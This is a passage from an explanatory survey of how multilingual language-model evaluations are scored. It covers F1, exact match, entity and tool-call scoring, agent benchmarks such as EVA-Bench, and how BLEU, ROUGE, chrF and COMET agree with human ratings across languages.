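Character F1 gives the four correct answers fairly similar scores, but it gives the wrong one 0.63 because "Berliini" and "Helsinki" share five letters. In Chinese, Berlin is 柏林, which shares no character with the Chinese name for Helsinki and scores 0. Wrong answers therefore tend to score higher in languages with an alphabet than in Chinese. The argument of So and colleagues about chance overlap holds for kanji, but Japanese writes most foreign names in katakana, a script with only a few dozen basic signs. Helsinki (ヘルシンキ) and Berlin (ベルリン) share two of them, for an F1 of 0.44.

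Three-character recall does best in this example because longer sequences rarely match by chance. *Not All Languages are Equal* (2024) uses it as its main measure and reports a similar trend when a language model graded the answers. The measure suits Chinese less well. A two-character answer such as 北京 ("Beijing") contains no three-character sequence, so the program needs a special rule for it. Because the measure ignores precision, a model can also raise its score by naming several candidates.

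TLNLS gives the wrong Finnish answer the same score as the correct English one. It counts "in" as a whole extra word but the Turkish ending as only two extra letters, so the advantage English originally had shifts to Turkish. This matters little in a test that is only in Hebrew, but it makes TLNLS a poor basis for comparing Hebrew with English.

### Comparing scores between languages

A gap in F1 between two languages reflects both the model's ability and how F1 treats each language. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in both English and Finnish, but half of its correct answers add "in" to a city's name where the reference answer has only the name. In English, "in Helsinki" gets partial credit because it still contains "Helsinki". Finnish expresses "in" with an ending, so "Helsingissä" doesn't match "Helsinki" and scores 0. If wrong answers also score 0, the model's average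 F1 is 67% in English and 40% in Finnish, a 27-point gap that comes entirely from the scoring.

In the *M2QA* results, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 45.1% on answerable questions in German and 29.7% in Chinese when text was split at spaces. Splitting the Chinese text with jieba, a word segmenter, raised the Chinese average to 46.0%. The original gap was therefore no evidence that the model was weaker in Chinese. The new scores don't prove that it was equally good in both languages, because the questions differ and a jieba word isn't the same unit as a German word.

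The number of reference answers also affects the result, because the program keeps the highest score among them. Lewis and colleagues rescored three models on English SQuAD with one reference answer per question instead of several. F1 fell by 5.5 to 6.2 points, and exact match by 8 to 11. If a test has three reference answers in English and one in Swahili, a model can appear several points worse in Swahili for this reason alone. *MLQA* avoids this by keeping a single reference answer in every language.

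Separate scoring rules for each language are better than English rules for all of them. *XHotpotQA* (2026), whose questions require combining facts from texts in different languages, normalises and splits answers according to the language of the question. These rules make each score fairer but do not put the scores on a common scale. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (*On the Tip of the Tongue*, 2026) use the official rules of MKQA, a set of questions translated from English. Those rules split Chinese and Japanese by character and other languages by word. The researchers state that the F1 scores for Chinese and Japanese are not comparable with those for the other languages.

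Exact match avoids F1's problem of how to split answers into units, but it still depends on word endings, spelling and the list of accepted answers. A comparison between languages is more convincing if speakers of each language have also graded a sample of the answers, or if an automatic matcher that agrees well with those speakers has graded all of them.

### Ranking models within one language

Ranking models within one language is safer, because all the models face the same questions, reference answers and rules. If the measure rejects the same share of every model's correct answers, the order doesn't change. *Quasar* says of its own imperfect scoring that a comparison between systems "may still be meaningful".

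Cohen and colleagues scored five models in Hebrew, and exact match, F1 and TLNLS all ranked them in the same order. Sok and colleagues tested 16 models in seven languages, with and without the first token of the correct answer as a hint. With the hint, exact match, F1 and the grades given by a language model rose for every model in every language. The size of the gain is less certain, because the hint may also have steered models towards the exact wording of the reference answer.

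However, the ranking can change when models present their answers differently. On the Chinese news questions in *M2QA*, XLM-R led GPT-3.5 by 39.7% to 27.9% when the scoring program split text at spaces, but GPT-3.5 led by 49.3% to 41.0% when the program used jieba, a Chinese word segmenter. XLM-R copied its answers from the text, including the spaces. GPT-3.5 wrote its own and probably often left the spaces out, so splitting at spaces would have produced no match even when the characters were identical.

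The language of the reply can have the same effect. Chirkova and colleagues asked questions in Russian and supplied passages in English. With a Russian prompt that asked only for a short answer, Command-R scored 50.1% on three-character recall and SOLAR-10.7B scored 41.4%. When they added an instruction to answer in Russian, SOLAR led by 56.6% to 53.2%, and its share of replies in Russian rose from 59% to over 99%. The second ranking is better evidence of which model found the answers, because the first mostly reflected which one replied in Russian without being told to.

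Wordiness can reverse a ranking even in English. Suppose one model gets 70% of the questions right and answers with only the name, while another gets 80% right but always writes "The answer is Helsinki". The second model gets an F1 of 0.5 for each correct answer, so it scores 40% and the first scores 70%. Something similar may have happened to ChatGPT in the Hebrew test, where it came last with an exact match of 9.4% and an F1 of 32.2%. Cohen and colleagues found that it often gave wrong answers, but also that its correct answers tended to include too much or too little text. Extra words lower the score on all three of the measures they used, so the agreement between those measures doesn't show that ChatGPT gave the fewest correct answers.

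Differences in inflection lower scores more in some languages than in others. If the reference answer is *Helsinki*, a model that answers *Helsingissä* ("in Helsinki") gets no credit under word-level F1, although its Finnish may be more natural than the bare name. In English, answering *in Helsinki* loses only a third of the credit, because the name still matches. Asking for names in their dictionary form reduces the problem, but the score then depends partly on how well each model follows that instruction.

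A tester can check a ranking of models by scoring the same outputs with measures that have different weaknesses, such as F1, which penalises extra words, and three-character recall, which does not. If the ranking changes, someone who reads the language should look at the answers that score high on one measure and low on the other. A few dozen answers per model are often enough to show whether the models differ in knowledge or only in phrasing.

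## Exact match and F1 for labels, entities and tool calls

Exact match and F1 are more reliable when the tester can specify the correct outputs in advance. If a model labels a Swahili film review as positive or negative, there are only two possible answers and no paraphrases. Marking the names in a text, turning a command into a form that software can process, and calling a tool (having another program do something, such as change a booking) also leave few correct outputs. But these three tasks include some free text, where the problems with word forms and spelling can return.

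Structured tests matter most for languages that have few tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the 160 low-resource languages in their audit typically have tests for only one to three kinds of task, while the ten best-resourced languages have a median of 14.

### Labels and the two averages of F1

In classification, the model assigns each item a label from a fixed list, and accuracy is the share of items with the right label. Accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose a test has 90 negative and 10 positive reviews, and a model always answers "negative". Its accuracy is 90%, although it mislabels every positive review.

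The tester can instead compute F1 for each label. Precision is then the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the items that should have the label to which the model assigns it.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 90/100 | 90/90 | 0.95 |
| Positive | 0 (never used) | 0/10 | 0 |

Macro F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, here 0.47, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. Micro F1 adds up the counts for all labels and then computes a single F1, here 0.90, the same as accuracy. Micro F1 and accuracy are always equal when every item has exactly one label and the tester counts all the labels, so reporting both adds nothing. They can differ when an item may have several labels.

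Macro F1 is better when the rare label matters, as in detecting threats, but it is noisy. If the model recognised one of the ten positive reviews, its accuracy would rise by one point and its macro F1 by nine.

The mix of labels also affects comparisons between languages. On a second test with 50 negative and 50 positive reviews, the same useless model would have an accuracy of 50% and a macro F1 of 0.33. Its accuracy would differ by 40 points between the two tests and its macro F1 by 14 points, without any difference in ability.

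Pooling can also hide differences between languages. In *τ-Multilingual*, a test of voice agents in six languages, Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to detect unnatural phrasing and compared its verdicts with those of native speakers. The pooled micro F1 was 89.4%, but F1 was 97.9% in Spanish and 81.4% in Hindi.

### Names must match in extent and type

In named entity recognition, the model finds the names in a text and gives each a type, such as person or place. Entity-level F1 counts whole names, and a name is correct only if both its extent and its type match the reference answer:

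precision = correct names / names in the output

recall = correct names / names in the reference answer

Suppose the reference answer for the Swahili sentence *Rais Julius Nyerere alitembelea Nairobi*, "President Julius Nyerere visited Nairobi", has *Julius Nyerere* as a person and *Nairobi* as a place. If the model gives *Rais Julius Nyerere* and *Nairobi*, only *Nairobi* is correct. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5. Token F1, which gives credit for shared words, would be 0.86.

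If the model had left the president out, it would have had a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/2, for a higher F1 of 0.67. A name with an extra word lowers F1 more than a missing name because it counts both as a wrong name in the output and as a missed name from the reference answer. This penalty is reasonable if software will look the name up in a register, but too harsh if a journalist only wants to know who appears in an article.

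Older systems labelled every word, so their output showed where each name began and ended. A language model writes a list, which a program has to convert back into word labels. *AfroBench* includes prompts for this task on MasakhaNER, a set of labelled texts in African languages by Adelani, Abbott and colleagues (2021). The model must write each name after its type, with two dollar signs between the pairs, as in "PERSON: Julius Nyerere $$ LOCATION: Nairobi". A program can then split the reply at the dollar signs, split each pair at the colon and search the sentence for the name.

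Each of these steps can fail even when the model has found the right names. The prompt forbids grouping several names under one type, presumably because a simple program would read the group as one long name. The search also fails if the model changes a name's form. For example, if a Zulu sentence contains *eGoli* ("in Johannesburg") and the model writes the dictionary form *iGoli*, the search finds no match. If a name occurs twice, the list doesn't show which occurrence it refers to. Testers who don't need positions can skip the search and compare the two lists of names and types directly.

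*OpenNER 1.0* (2024), which puts datasets in more than 50 languages into a common format, reports entity-level results on *MasakhaNER 2.0* (2022). Across six model configurations, F1 ranges from 91.9% to 94.5% in Swahili and from 71.7% to 89.2% in Zulu. The choice of model therefore matters much more in Zulu, which a tester who looked only at Swahili would miss.

An overall F1 can also overstate how well a model will do on new texts. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports that AfroXLMR-large reached an overall F1 of 91.0% in Ewe, but 79.7% on names absent from its training data and 74.2% on names of four or more words. Long names leave more room for errors about where a name begins or ends. But in Ghomala', a language of Cameroon, the same model did slightly better on long names than on names overall.

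### Commands and whole frames

A voice assistant has to turn "wake me at nine on Friday morning" into something that its software can carry out. Researchers call the result a frame. It consists of an intent, which is the kind of action the user wants, and slots, which hold the details. *Evaluating Byte and Wordpiece Level Models for Massively Multilingual Semantic Parsing* (2022) gives a Spanish example in the notation of MTOP, an earlier dataset:

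[IN:ALARM_SET [SL:TIME nueve de la mañana ] [SL:DATE viernes ] ]

In an example from *MASSIVE* (2022), the intent is to set an alarm, and the slots hold the time, "nine in the morning", and the day, "Friday". Professional translators put the English commands into 50 other languages and replaced many of the Western names with local ones. The dataset has 60 intents and 55 kinds of slot.

Testers can score such a frame in three ways. Intent accuracy is ordinary classification accuracy. Slot F1 works like entity-level F1, so a slot counts only if its type and value are both right. Whole-frame exact match gives 1 if the intent and every slot are right, and 0 otherwise.

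Whole-frame exact match falls quickly as commands get longer. If a model gets each of a command's five slots right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right in 0.9⁵ = 59% of cases. Real frame scores are usually somewhat higher than this, because errors tend to cluster in the same difficult commands.

The three models in *MASSIVE*, after training on all the languages, recognised 83% to 84% of intents in Chinese as written in Taiwan, but got the whole frame right in only 58% to 61% of cases. After training on English alone, they recognised 52% to 60% of intents and got 15% to 27% of frames right. Having no Chinese training data therefore reduced intent accuracy by about a third and frame exact match by about two thirds. In Japanese, the frame score without Japanese training data was only 4% to 10%, which problems with dividing the text into words may partly explain.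 These models are old and small, but frame exact match is also the stricter measure for current models, because it requires the intent and every slot to be right.

Frame exact match is closer to what users experience, since an alarm on the wrong day is useless. Slot F1 is more helpful to a developer who wants to know whether the model struggles with times or with dates. Both can count a harmless difference as an error. If the model includes the article and writes *las nueve de la mañana*, the slot is marked wrong, although the alarm would ring at the same time.

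### Running the output and checking the result

The tester could avoid that last problem by setting both alarms and comparing the times. In this method, called execution-based checking, the scorer runs the output and compares the result instead of the text.

Exact match can reject a correct database query. Suppose the task is to list the customers who live in Nairobi and joined after 2020. One query checks the city first and the year second, while another does the reverse. If one is the reference answer, exact match would reject the other, even though both return the same customers. Comparing the returned records avoids this error, and the comparison works the same way whatever language the user's question is in.

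Scoring a query by running it can also mark a wrong query as correct. If the question asks for customers in Nairobi and every Kenyan customer in the test database lives there, a query for customers in Kenya returns the right list. Using several databases with different contents makes such coincidences less likely.

Many tests of tool calls use a method between exact match and F1. *MASSIVE-Agents* (Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, 2025) turned the commands of *MASSIVE* into 47,020 tool-calling items in 52 languages, with 55 functions and 286 arguments. An argument is a value that the model passes to a function, such as the time for an alarm. The scoring program breaks each call down into its function and arguments (an abstract syntax tree) and compares them with the reference answer, so spacing doesn't matter but the argument values still have to match.

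### Argument values in the wrong language

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes a tool-call error that English tests can't reveal. The model understands the request and chooses the right tool, but copies argument values from the user's language when the tool expects English. For example, if a Swahili speaker asks for a flight in the morning (*asubuhi*) and the booking tool accepts only "morning", "afternoon" or "evening", the call will fail if the model passes on *asubuhi*.

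A model can also call the right function but fill in the values in English, as in the example of a Spanish food order in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026). *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* (2025) found that a model trained on English calls tended to give English values where the reference answer had Arabic ones. It concludes that the main obstacle to correct calls is often keeping to the required format, not comprehension.

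Ordinary exact match counts all of this as a wrong call, just like a call to the wrong function. Chauhan and colleagues therefore score each call in five steps:

1. Did the model recognise that it needed a tool?
2. Did it choose the right one?
3. Did it supply all the required arguments?
4. Are the text values in the user's language?
5. Does the whole call match the reference answer?

Each step counts only if the model passed the earlier ones, so a developer can see where calls go wrong. A model that fails mostly at the fourth step needs different training from one that fails mostly at the second. For the last step, Chauhan and colleagues combine exact match with a measure of similarity in meaning, because they consider exact match too strict for free-form values such as a description of a meal.

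The penalty for a value in the wrong language is fair if the real tool would reject it. But if the tool's description doesn't specify a language, the score partly measures whether the model's choice happens to match the test maker's convention. Chauhan and colleagues assume that values from the user stay in the user's language unless the tool requires another. When they translated an English test into Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch, they translated descriptions and search terms but left identifiers and fixed formats unchanged.

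### Agents that carry out whole tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, often using tools. *MAPS* (2025) translated four English agent benchmarks into other languages. On GAIA, which has real-world tasks for a general assistant, the average score over three runs was 47% in English, 40% in Russian and 31% in Arabic. On SWE-Bench, where the agent repairs software, it was 31% in both English and Arabic, and 28% in Hindi. The gap is probably smaller on SWE-Bench because the agent works mostly on program code, which doesn't change with the language of the request.

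Some of the loss on GAIA may come from the translations. LILT's *multilingual agent benchmarks beyond translation* reports that success rates rose significantly after people corrected errors in translated agent tasks. LILT sells translation services, so it has an interest in this result, but the explanation is plausible because an agent can't find a document if the translation has changed its title.

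In tau-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer, changing orders or bookings while following a company's rules. *SEATauBench* (2026) adapts it to five Southeast Asian languages in stages, starting with the conversation alone and then adding the tool descriptions and the company's data. Agents generally succeeded less often as more of the material was in the local language, and the ranking of the models changed between stages. A test that translates only the customer's words may therefore overestimate how well an agent would work in a company whose records are in Thai or Vietnamese.

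In *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside voice agents, one model scored 30 points lower in Marathi than in English, and another scored more than 20 points lower in Tamil. *MTVA-Bench* does not attribute these gaps to language, because each language had different agents and tasks.

### How EVA-Bench computes accuracy

Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, test voice agents on 213 scenarios from airline customer service, IT support and hospital human resources. A simulated caller speaks with the agent, which can look up and change records in a database. A call passes on accuracy only if it meets three conditions:

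- The database ends up exactly as it should. A program computes a hash, a short code that changes if any record changes, and compares it with the hash of the correct final database. One missing or extra change fails the call.
- A model judge scores the agent at least 0.5 for staying faithful to the company's rules, the records and the caller's words.
- Another model judge, which listens to the audio, scores the agent at least 0.95 for speaking the right words, particularly names, codes and amounts.

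The strict database check is fair only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of tau-bench, points out that the original still has tasks that are unsolvable or have no single correct outcome. According to ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* (2026), a language model generated each EVA-Bench scenario together with its correct final database, and people then reviewed the scenarios. ServiceNow also had three leading models attempt a text version, and kept only scenarios that at least one of them solved. These checks make faulty scenarios much less likely, though the models and reviewers could all have missed a second valid solution.

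On December 2, 2026, ServiceNow published results for nine languages in *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual*. Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), an AI-written French summary, gives the main figures. All six systems did worse outside English, and the share of calls that passed on accuracy was 17 points lower on average. These are the average losses for the languages at either extreme:

| Language | Loss in accuracy against English |
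|---|---|
| Japanese | 35 points |
| Korean | 26 points |
| German | 6 points |

The English ranking didn't carry over to Japanese, so English scores would have been a poor guide for a company choosing an agent for Japanese customers. Cartesia's agent fell from 86% in English to 32% in Japanese, and ElevenAgents fell from 79% to 26%, while a version of Gemini 3.8 Live reached 50% in Japanese.

No system passed more than 12% of the scenarios in all nine languages, and Cartesia's agent passed only 7%. These scores make the systems look worse than they are, because a scenario counts only if the system passes it in every language, just as a whole-frame score requires every slot to be right. A system that passed 75% of the scenarios in each language, with results independent across languages, would pass only 0.75⁹ = 7.5% in all nine. Few callers need the same agent in nine languages, so the scores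 for single languages are more useful.

Because accuracy includes the two judges' scores, the losses don't come only from wrong database changes. An agent may have booked the right flight but misread the confirmation code aloud, or a judge may have been less reliable in Japanese. Reporting the database check separately for each language would distinguish these cases.

### Why Korean callers fail the identity check

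Ray and colleagues report task completion separately. They adapted 150 tasks to each of six languages and tested five configurations of voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI in 4,500 calls. Completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 points of English, but it was 8.4 points lower than English in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean. They also looked for the causes of these losses.

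Much of the loss in these two languages occurred when the agent had to find the caller's record. For the GPT and Gemini agents, exact lookups succeeded in 81% to 85% of English calls, but only 60% to 74% of Mandarin calls and 26% to 56% of Korean ones. Korean and Chinese callers give their family name first, and the agents often entered it as the given name. The lookup worked only if each name was in the right field, so an agent may have understood every word and still failed the task.

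The script of the records also affected scores, but not consistently. When Ray and colleagues replaced names in Latin letters with names in Chinese characters, one GPT configuration's score on Mandarin tasks rose from 37% to 53%. The corresponding change to Hindi script lowered its score from 63% to 37%. Each figure rests on only 30 tasks, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

Text agents completed 82.0% of the same Korean tasks, about twice the voice agents' 40.9%. The text and voice agents used different models, so speech may not explain the whole gap, but a voice agent's low score is weak evidence that language models are bad at Korean.

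### Correct calls in unnatural language

A perfect score on a varied set of such tasks is good evidence that a model understood the requests, since it could hardly have made all the right changes otherwise. But it is no more evidence that the model writes well in the language than a multiple-choice score is, because the scored output is only a label, a copied name or a function call.

In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) independently varied the languages of the instruction, the source text and the reply across all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese. The language of the reply had the largest effect on performance, so tests that leave out writing may leave out the hardest part of the task.

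Ray and colleagues used the same calls to measure task completion and the share of the agent's utterances that were naturally phrased and accurately spoken. xAI's Grok completed the most tasks in every language, 75.1% on average, but had the lowest share of such utterances, 52.3%. The GPT configuration with the highest share, 67.5%, completed only 55.7% of the tasks.

Native speakers who reviewed the calls found a Portuguese sentence meaning "no flight has yet been flown" and Korean replies in which the agent read out the internal names of its tools. In Hindi, where verbs show the speaker's gender, agents with a female voice used masculine forms for themselves in about half of the calls. The prompt hadn't told them which gender to use, but a Hindi speaker would notice the mismatch at once. The database check would pass all of these calls if the right records had changed.

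## Overlap scores and trained metrics for longer texts

A good summary or letter can be written in thousands of ways, whereas a name or a tool call has few correct forms. To score longer texts automatically, testers mostly use overlap metrics and trained metrics. Overlap metrics count the words or characters that the output shares with a reference text. Trained metrics are models trained on human ratings to predict a text's quality.

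### Why word overlap fails on a paragraph

Suppose the reference is "The court did not ban the party" and a model writes "The court did ban the party". All six words of the output are among the seven words of the reference, so F1 over all words is 0.92, although the output means the opposite. "Judges refused to outlaw the organisation" is a fair paraphrase, but it shares only "the" with the reference, so its F1 is 0.15.

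Overlap scores work better on three-word answers than on paragraphs. There are few other ways to phrase a three-word answer, and one wrong word lowers the score by about a third. But a 100-word summary that matches its reference except for a missing "not" still has an F1 of 0.995. Longer texts also allow more ways to phrase the same content, and two good summaries of an article may include different facts.

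### How BLEU, ROUGE and chrF are computed

All three metrics count n-grams, which are sequences of n words or characters. Kishore Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, for sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₂ is the precision for two-word sequences. With precision alone, a system could score well by writing only a few words that were likely to match. If the output is shorter than the reference, the brevity penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − reference length / output length). BLEU rewards long stretches of identical wording, and a single zero among the four precisions makes the whole score zero. Zeros are rare when the counts are summed over a whole test set, as Papineni and colleagues intended. For single sentences,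 programs usually replace zeros with small values, which is called smoothing.

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), turned to recall, because a summary's main fault may be leaving something out:

ROUGE-N = n-grams shared with the reference / n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it, so they get the same ROUGE-2 score. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5, because the first keeps three of the four reference words in order and the second keeps only two.

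Maja Popović's chrF, from 2015, uses characters. In the usual settings, which Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* lists, the program averages precision (P) and recall (R) over sequences of one to six characters and gives recall twice the weight:

chrF = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and word pairs.

The two sentences about the court score as follows. BLEU here includes the default smoothing of SacreBLEU, a widely used scoring program.

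| Metric | "The court did ban the party" | "Judges refused to outlaw the organisation" |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-2 (recall) | 0.67 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| chrF | 0.77 | 0.15 |

Every metric scores the false sentence much higher. ROUGE-L's sensitivity to word order doesn't help here, because deleting "not" leaves the other words in order.

### Why chrF suits inflected languages

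In Turkish, *evlerimizde* means "in our houses" and *evlerimizden* means "from our houses". BLEU and ROUGE compare whole words, so they count the two as different, as token F1 does. With *evlerimizden* as the reference, chrF gives *evlerimizde* 0.91 because all of the shorter word's character sequences occur in the longer one. According to Machine Translate, a reference site on translation technology, chrF is useful because matching characters helps to recognise different forms of a word.

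A score of 0.91 is high for a word that means "in their houses" instead of "out of their houses". Although chrF gives fairer credit for the right word in the wrong form, it does little to distinguish a harmless difference in form from one that changes the meaning.

### Human ratings of summaries in eight languages

Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, tested how well such metrics agree with readers. They chose eight languages according to how words are built:

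- Isolating languages, where most words have a single meaningful part: Chinese and Yoruba.
- Agglutinative languages, which join many parts with clear boundaries: Japanese and Turkish.
- Fusional languages, where the parts merge. The ending of Spanish *habló*, for example, marks both the past tense and "he" or "she". Spanish and Ukrainian are the low-fusional languages in the test, and Arabic and Hebrew the high-fusional ones.

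The only task was summarising news articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro each summarised 400 articles per language. In an earlier trial the ratings had bunched together, so Mondshine and colleagues deliberately damaged a third of the data. They replaced words with their dictionary forms, reordered sentences, swapped names or inserted an irrelevant sentence.

Thirty-six raters then read the articles and scored the summaries from 1 to 4 for coherence (whether the summary is grammatical and readable) and completeness (whether it covers the main ideas). The plan was to average three raters' scores for each summary. Agreement between raters was moderate, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40 for coherence and 0.47 for completeness, where 1 is perfect agreement. Japanese had only one rater and 188 annotations, far fewer than the other languages.

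The table shows how each metric correlates with human scores for coherence and completeness. A correlation of 1 means the metric and the human scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. BERTScore and MoverScore use a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and compare these lists. A tokenizer is a program that splits text into units.

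| Metric | Isolating | Agglutinative | Low fusional | High fusional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.08 | −0.25 / −0.20 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.08 | −0.07 / −0.03 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.27 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.01 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.19 / 0.15 | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | −0.23 / −0.18 |
| BLEU | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.11 / 0.07 | −0.30 / −0.10 |
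| chrF | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.09 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 0.14 | −0.46 / −0.38 |
| ROUGE-L, multilingual tokenizer | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.08 / 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L, tokenizer for the language | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| BLEU on dictionary forms | – | – | 0.15 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.40 |
| MoverScore | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.02 / 0.08 |
| BERTScore, multilingual model | 0.09 / 0.13 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.13 |
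| BERTScore, model for the language | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.32 / 0.21 | 0.20 / −0.03 | 0.17 / 0.15 |
| COMET | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.35 / 0.24 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.09 |

These correlations are all weak. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the ratings. Disagreement among the raters limits how high any metric's correlation could be, but a third of the data contained gross errors, which should have made scoring easier.

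Mondshine and colleagues conclude that overlap metrics suit fusional languages worst, to the point that better summaries get lower scores in the high-fusional group. Their results for single languages make this less clear. These are the correlations with coherence:

| Language | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L, multilingual tokenizer | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
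| Yoruba | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Japanese | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Turkish | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Spanish | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Ukrainian | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Hebrew | −0.26 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

The negative correlations come only from Hebrew; in Arabic, the other high-fusional language, they are slightly positive. The pooled chrF correlation of −0.46 is also more extreme than the result for either language, which suggests that pooling produced part of it. Raters gave Hebrew summaries an average of 3.8 for coherence and Arabic ones 2.6. If chrF tends to be lower in Hebrew for reasons unrelated to quality, pooling the languages creates a negative correlation even if there is none within either language. Pooling can also weaken a correlation. For chrF, the correlation was 0.22 in Japanese and 0.31 in Turkish,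 but only 0.09 for the two together.

Better tokenization raised the correlation for ROUGE-L in Hebrew from −0.26 to 0.46. Word structure is a plausible reason, since a tokenizer can split off Hebrew's attached words. Mondshine and colleagues also mention that some ROUGE programs mishandle text outside the Latin alphabet, so the new tokenizer may have fixed a software fault as well. The change made little difference in the other languages, except Turkish and Chinese, where it made the results worse.

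Replacing words with their dictionary forms raised BLEU's correlation with completeness in the high-fusional group from −0.10 to 0.40, the highest value in the table. But dictionary forms hide grammatical errors, as they do in short answers, so this version of BLEU may be a reasonable check on content but can't test how well a model writes Hebrew.

In the study, chrF had no clear advantage over ROUGE-L in inflected languages. This doesn't refute the case for using chrF in translation. Translations of the same sentence have to express the same content, so much of the difference between them may lie in word forms. Summaries can also differ in which content they include, and matching characters doesn't help with that.

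### How COMET learns from human ratings

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) trains a model to predict the score a person would give a translation. The training data consist of translations with three kinds of human judgement. In direct assessment, people rate each translation on a scale. In the second kind, they mark the errors, and the translation loses points for each one according to how serious it is. The third kind measures how much editing the translation needs.

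COMET takes a source text, the translation to be scored and a reference translation. A multilingual language model converts each into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the rest of the network combines the vectors into a single score. Training adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between this score and a human's score for the same translation. The trained metric can give a paraphrase a high score even if it shares no words with the reference, because texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors.

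A related metric, COMETKiwi, needs no reference translation. It therefore takes much less work to use in a new language, but it can only score a translation by comparing it with the source text.

In the study of summaries, COMET's scores matched the raters' judgments better than those of most other metrics, even though it was trained only on translation. Mondshine and colleagues used it to compare each summary with the reference summary, without the source article, so its scores could not show whether a statement absent from the reference summary was true.

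### Languages and tasks missing from the training data

A language can be missing from the text used to train a metric's underlying language model or from the human ratings used to train the metric itself. COMET-22, a common version of COMET, builds on XLM-RoBERTa, whose roughly 100 training languages don't include Yoruba. Its scores for the Yoruba summaries had correlations with the human ratings of 0.01 for coherence and 0.06 for completeness. BERTScore with multilingual BERT, which was trained on Yoruba text, reached 0.09 and 0.15 on the same summaries. These differences are small but in the expected direction.

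The usual tests of trained metrics can hide this problem. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) notes that its two main datasets contain only well-resourced languages that the metrics' underlying models support, so it adds a test on Bemba, a language of Zambia.

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition for translation metrics. Its 2022 report, subtitled *Stop Using BLEU*, described trained metrics as better and more robust. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics with human ratings in 16 language pairs, including English to Bhojpuri and English to Maasai, with about 20 translation systems for each pair. Large language models did best at deciding which of two systems was better overall. For single segments of text, however, the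 three best methods were chrF, YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which ranked above the trained metrics that had recently been strong. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare word vectors and are not trained on ratings.

Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and don't have a full explanation. The texts were longer and harder than before, and some of the languages were new, so the test material was less like the data the trained metrics had learned from. The way texts were chosen for human rating may also have favoured chrF. To save effort, people rated only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most, and the organisers measured that difference with chrF.

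Additional tests designed to expose weaknesses showed that current metrics can give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. The metrics also had systematic gender bias and agreed poorly with human judgments in low-resource languages. A high COMET score is therefore much weaker evidence of quality for a Maasai translation than for a German one.

### OmniScore: one metric for five tasks

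Training COMET required human ratings, which hardly exist for most tasks and languages. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead had GPT-4.1 rate about 564,000 texts in 107 languages and trained small models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, to predict those ratings. The resulting family of metrics, OmniScore, rates each text from 1 to 5 on informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness to the source.

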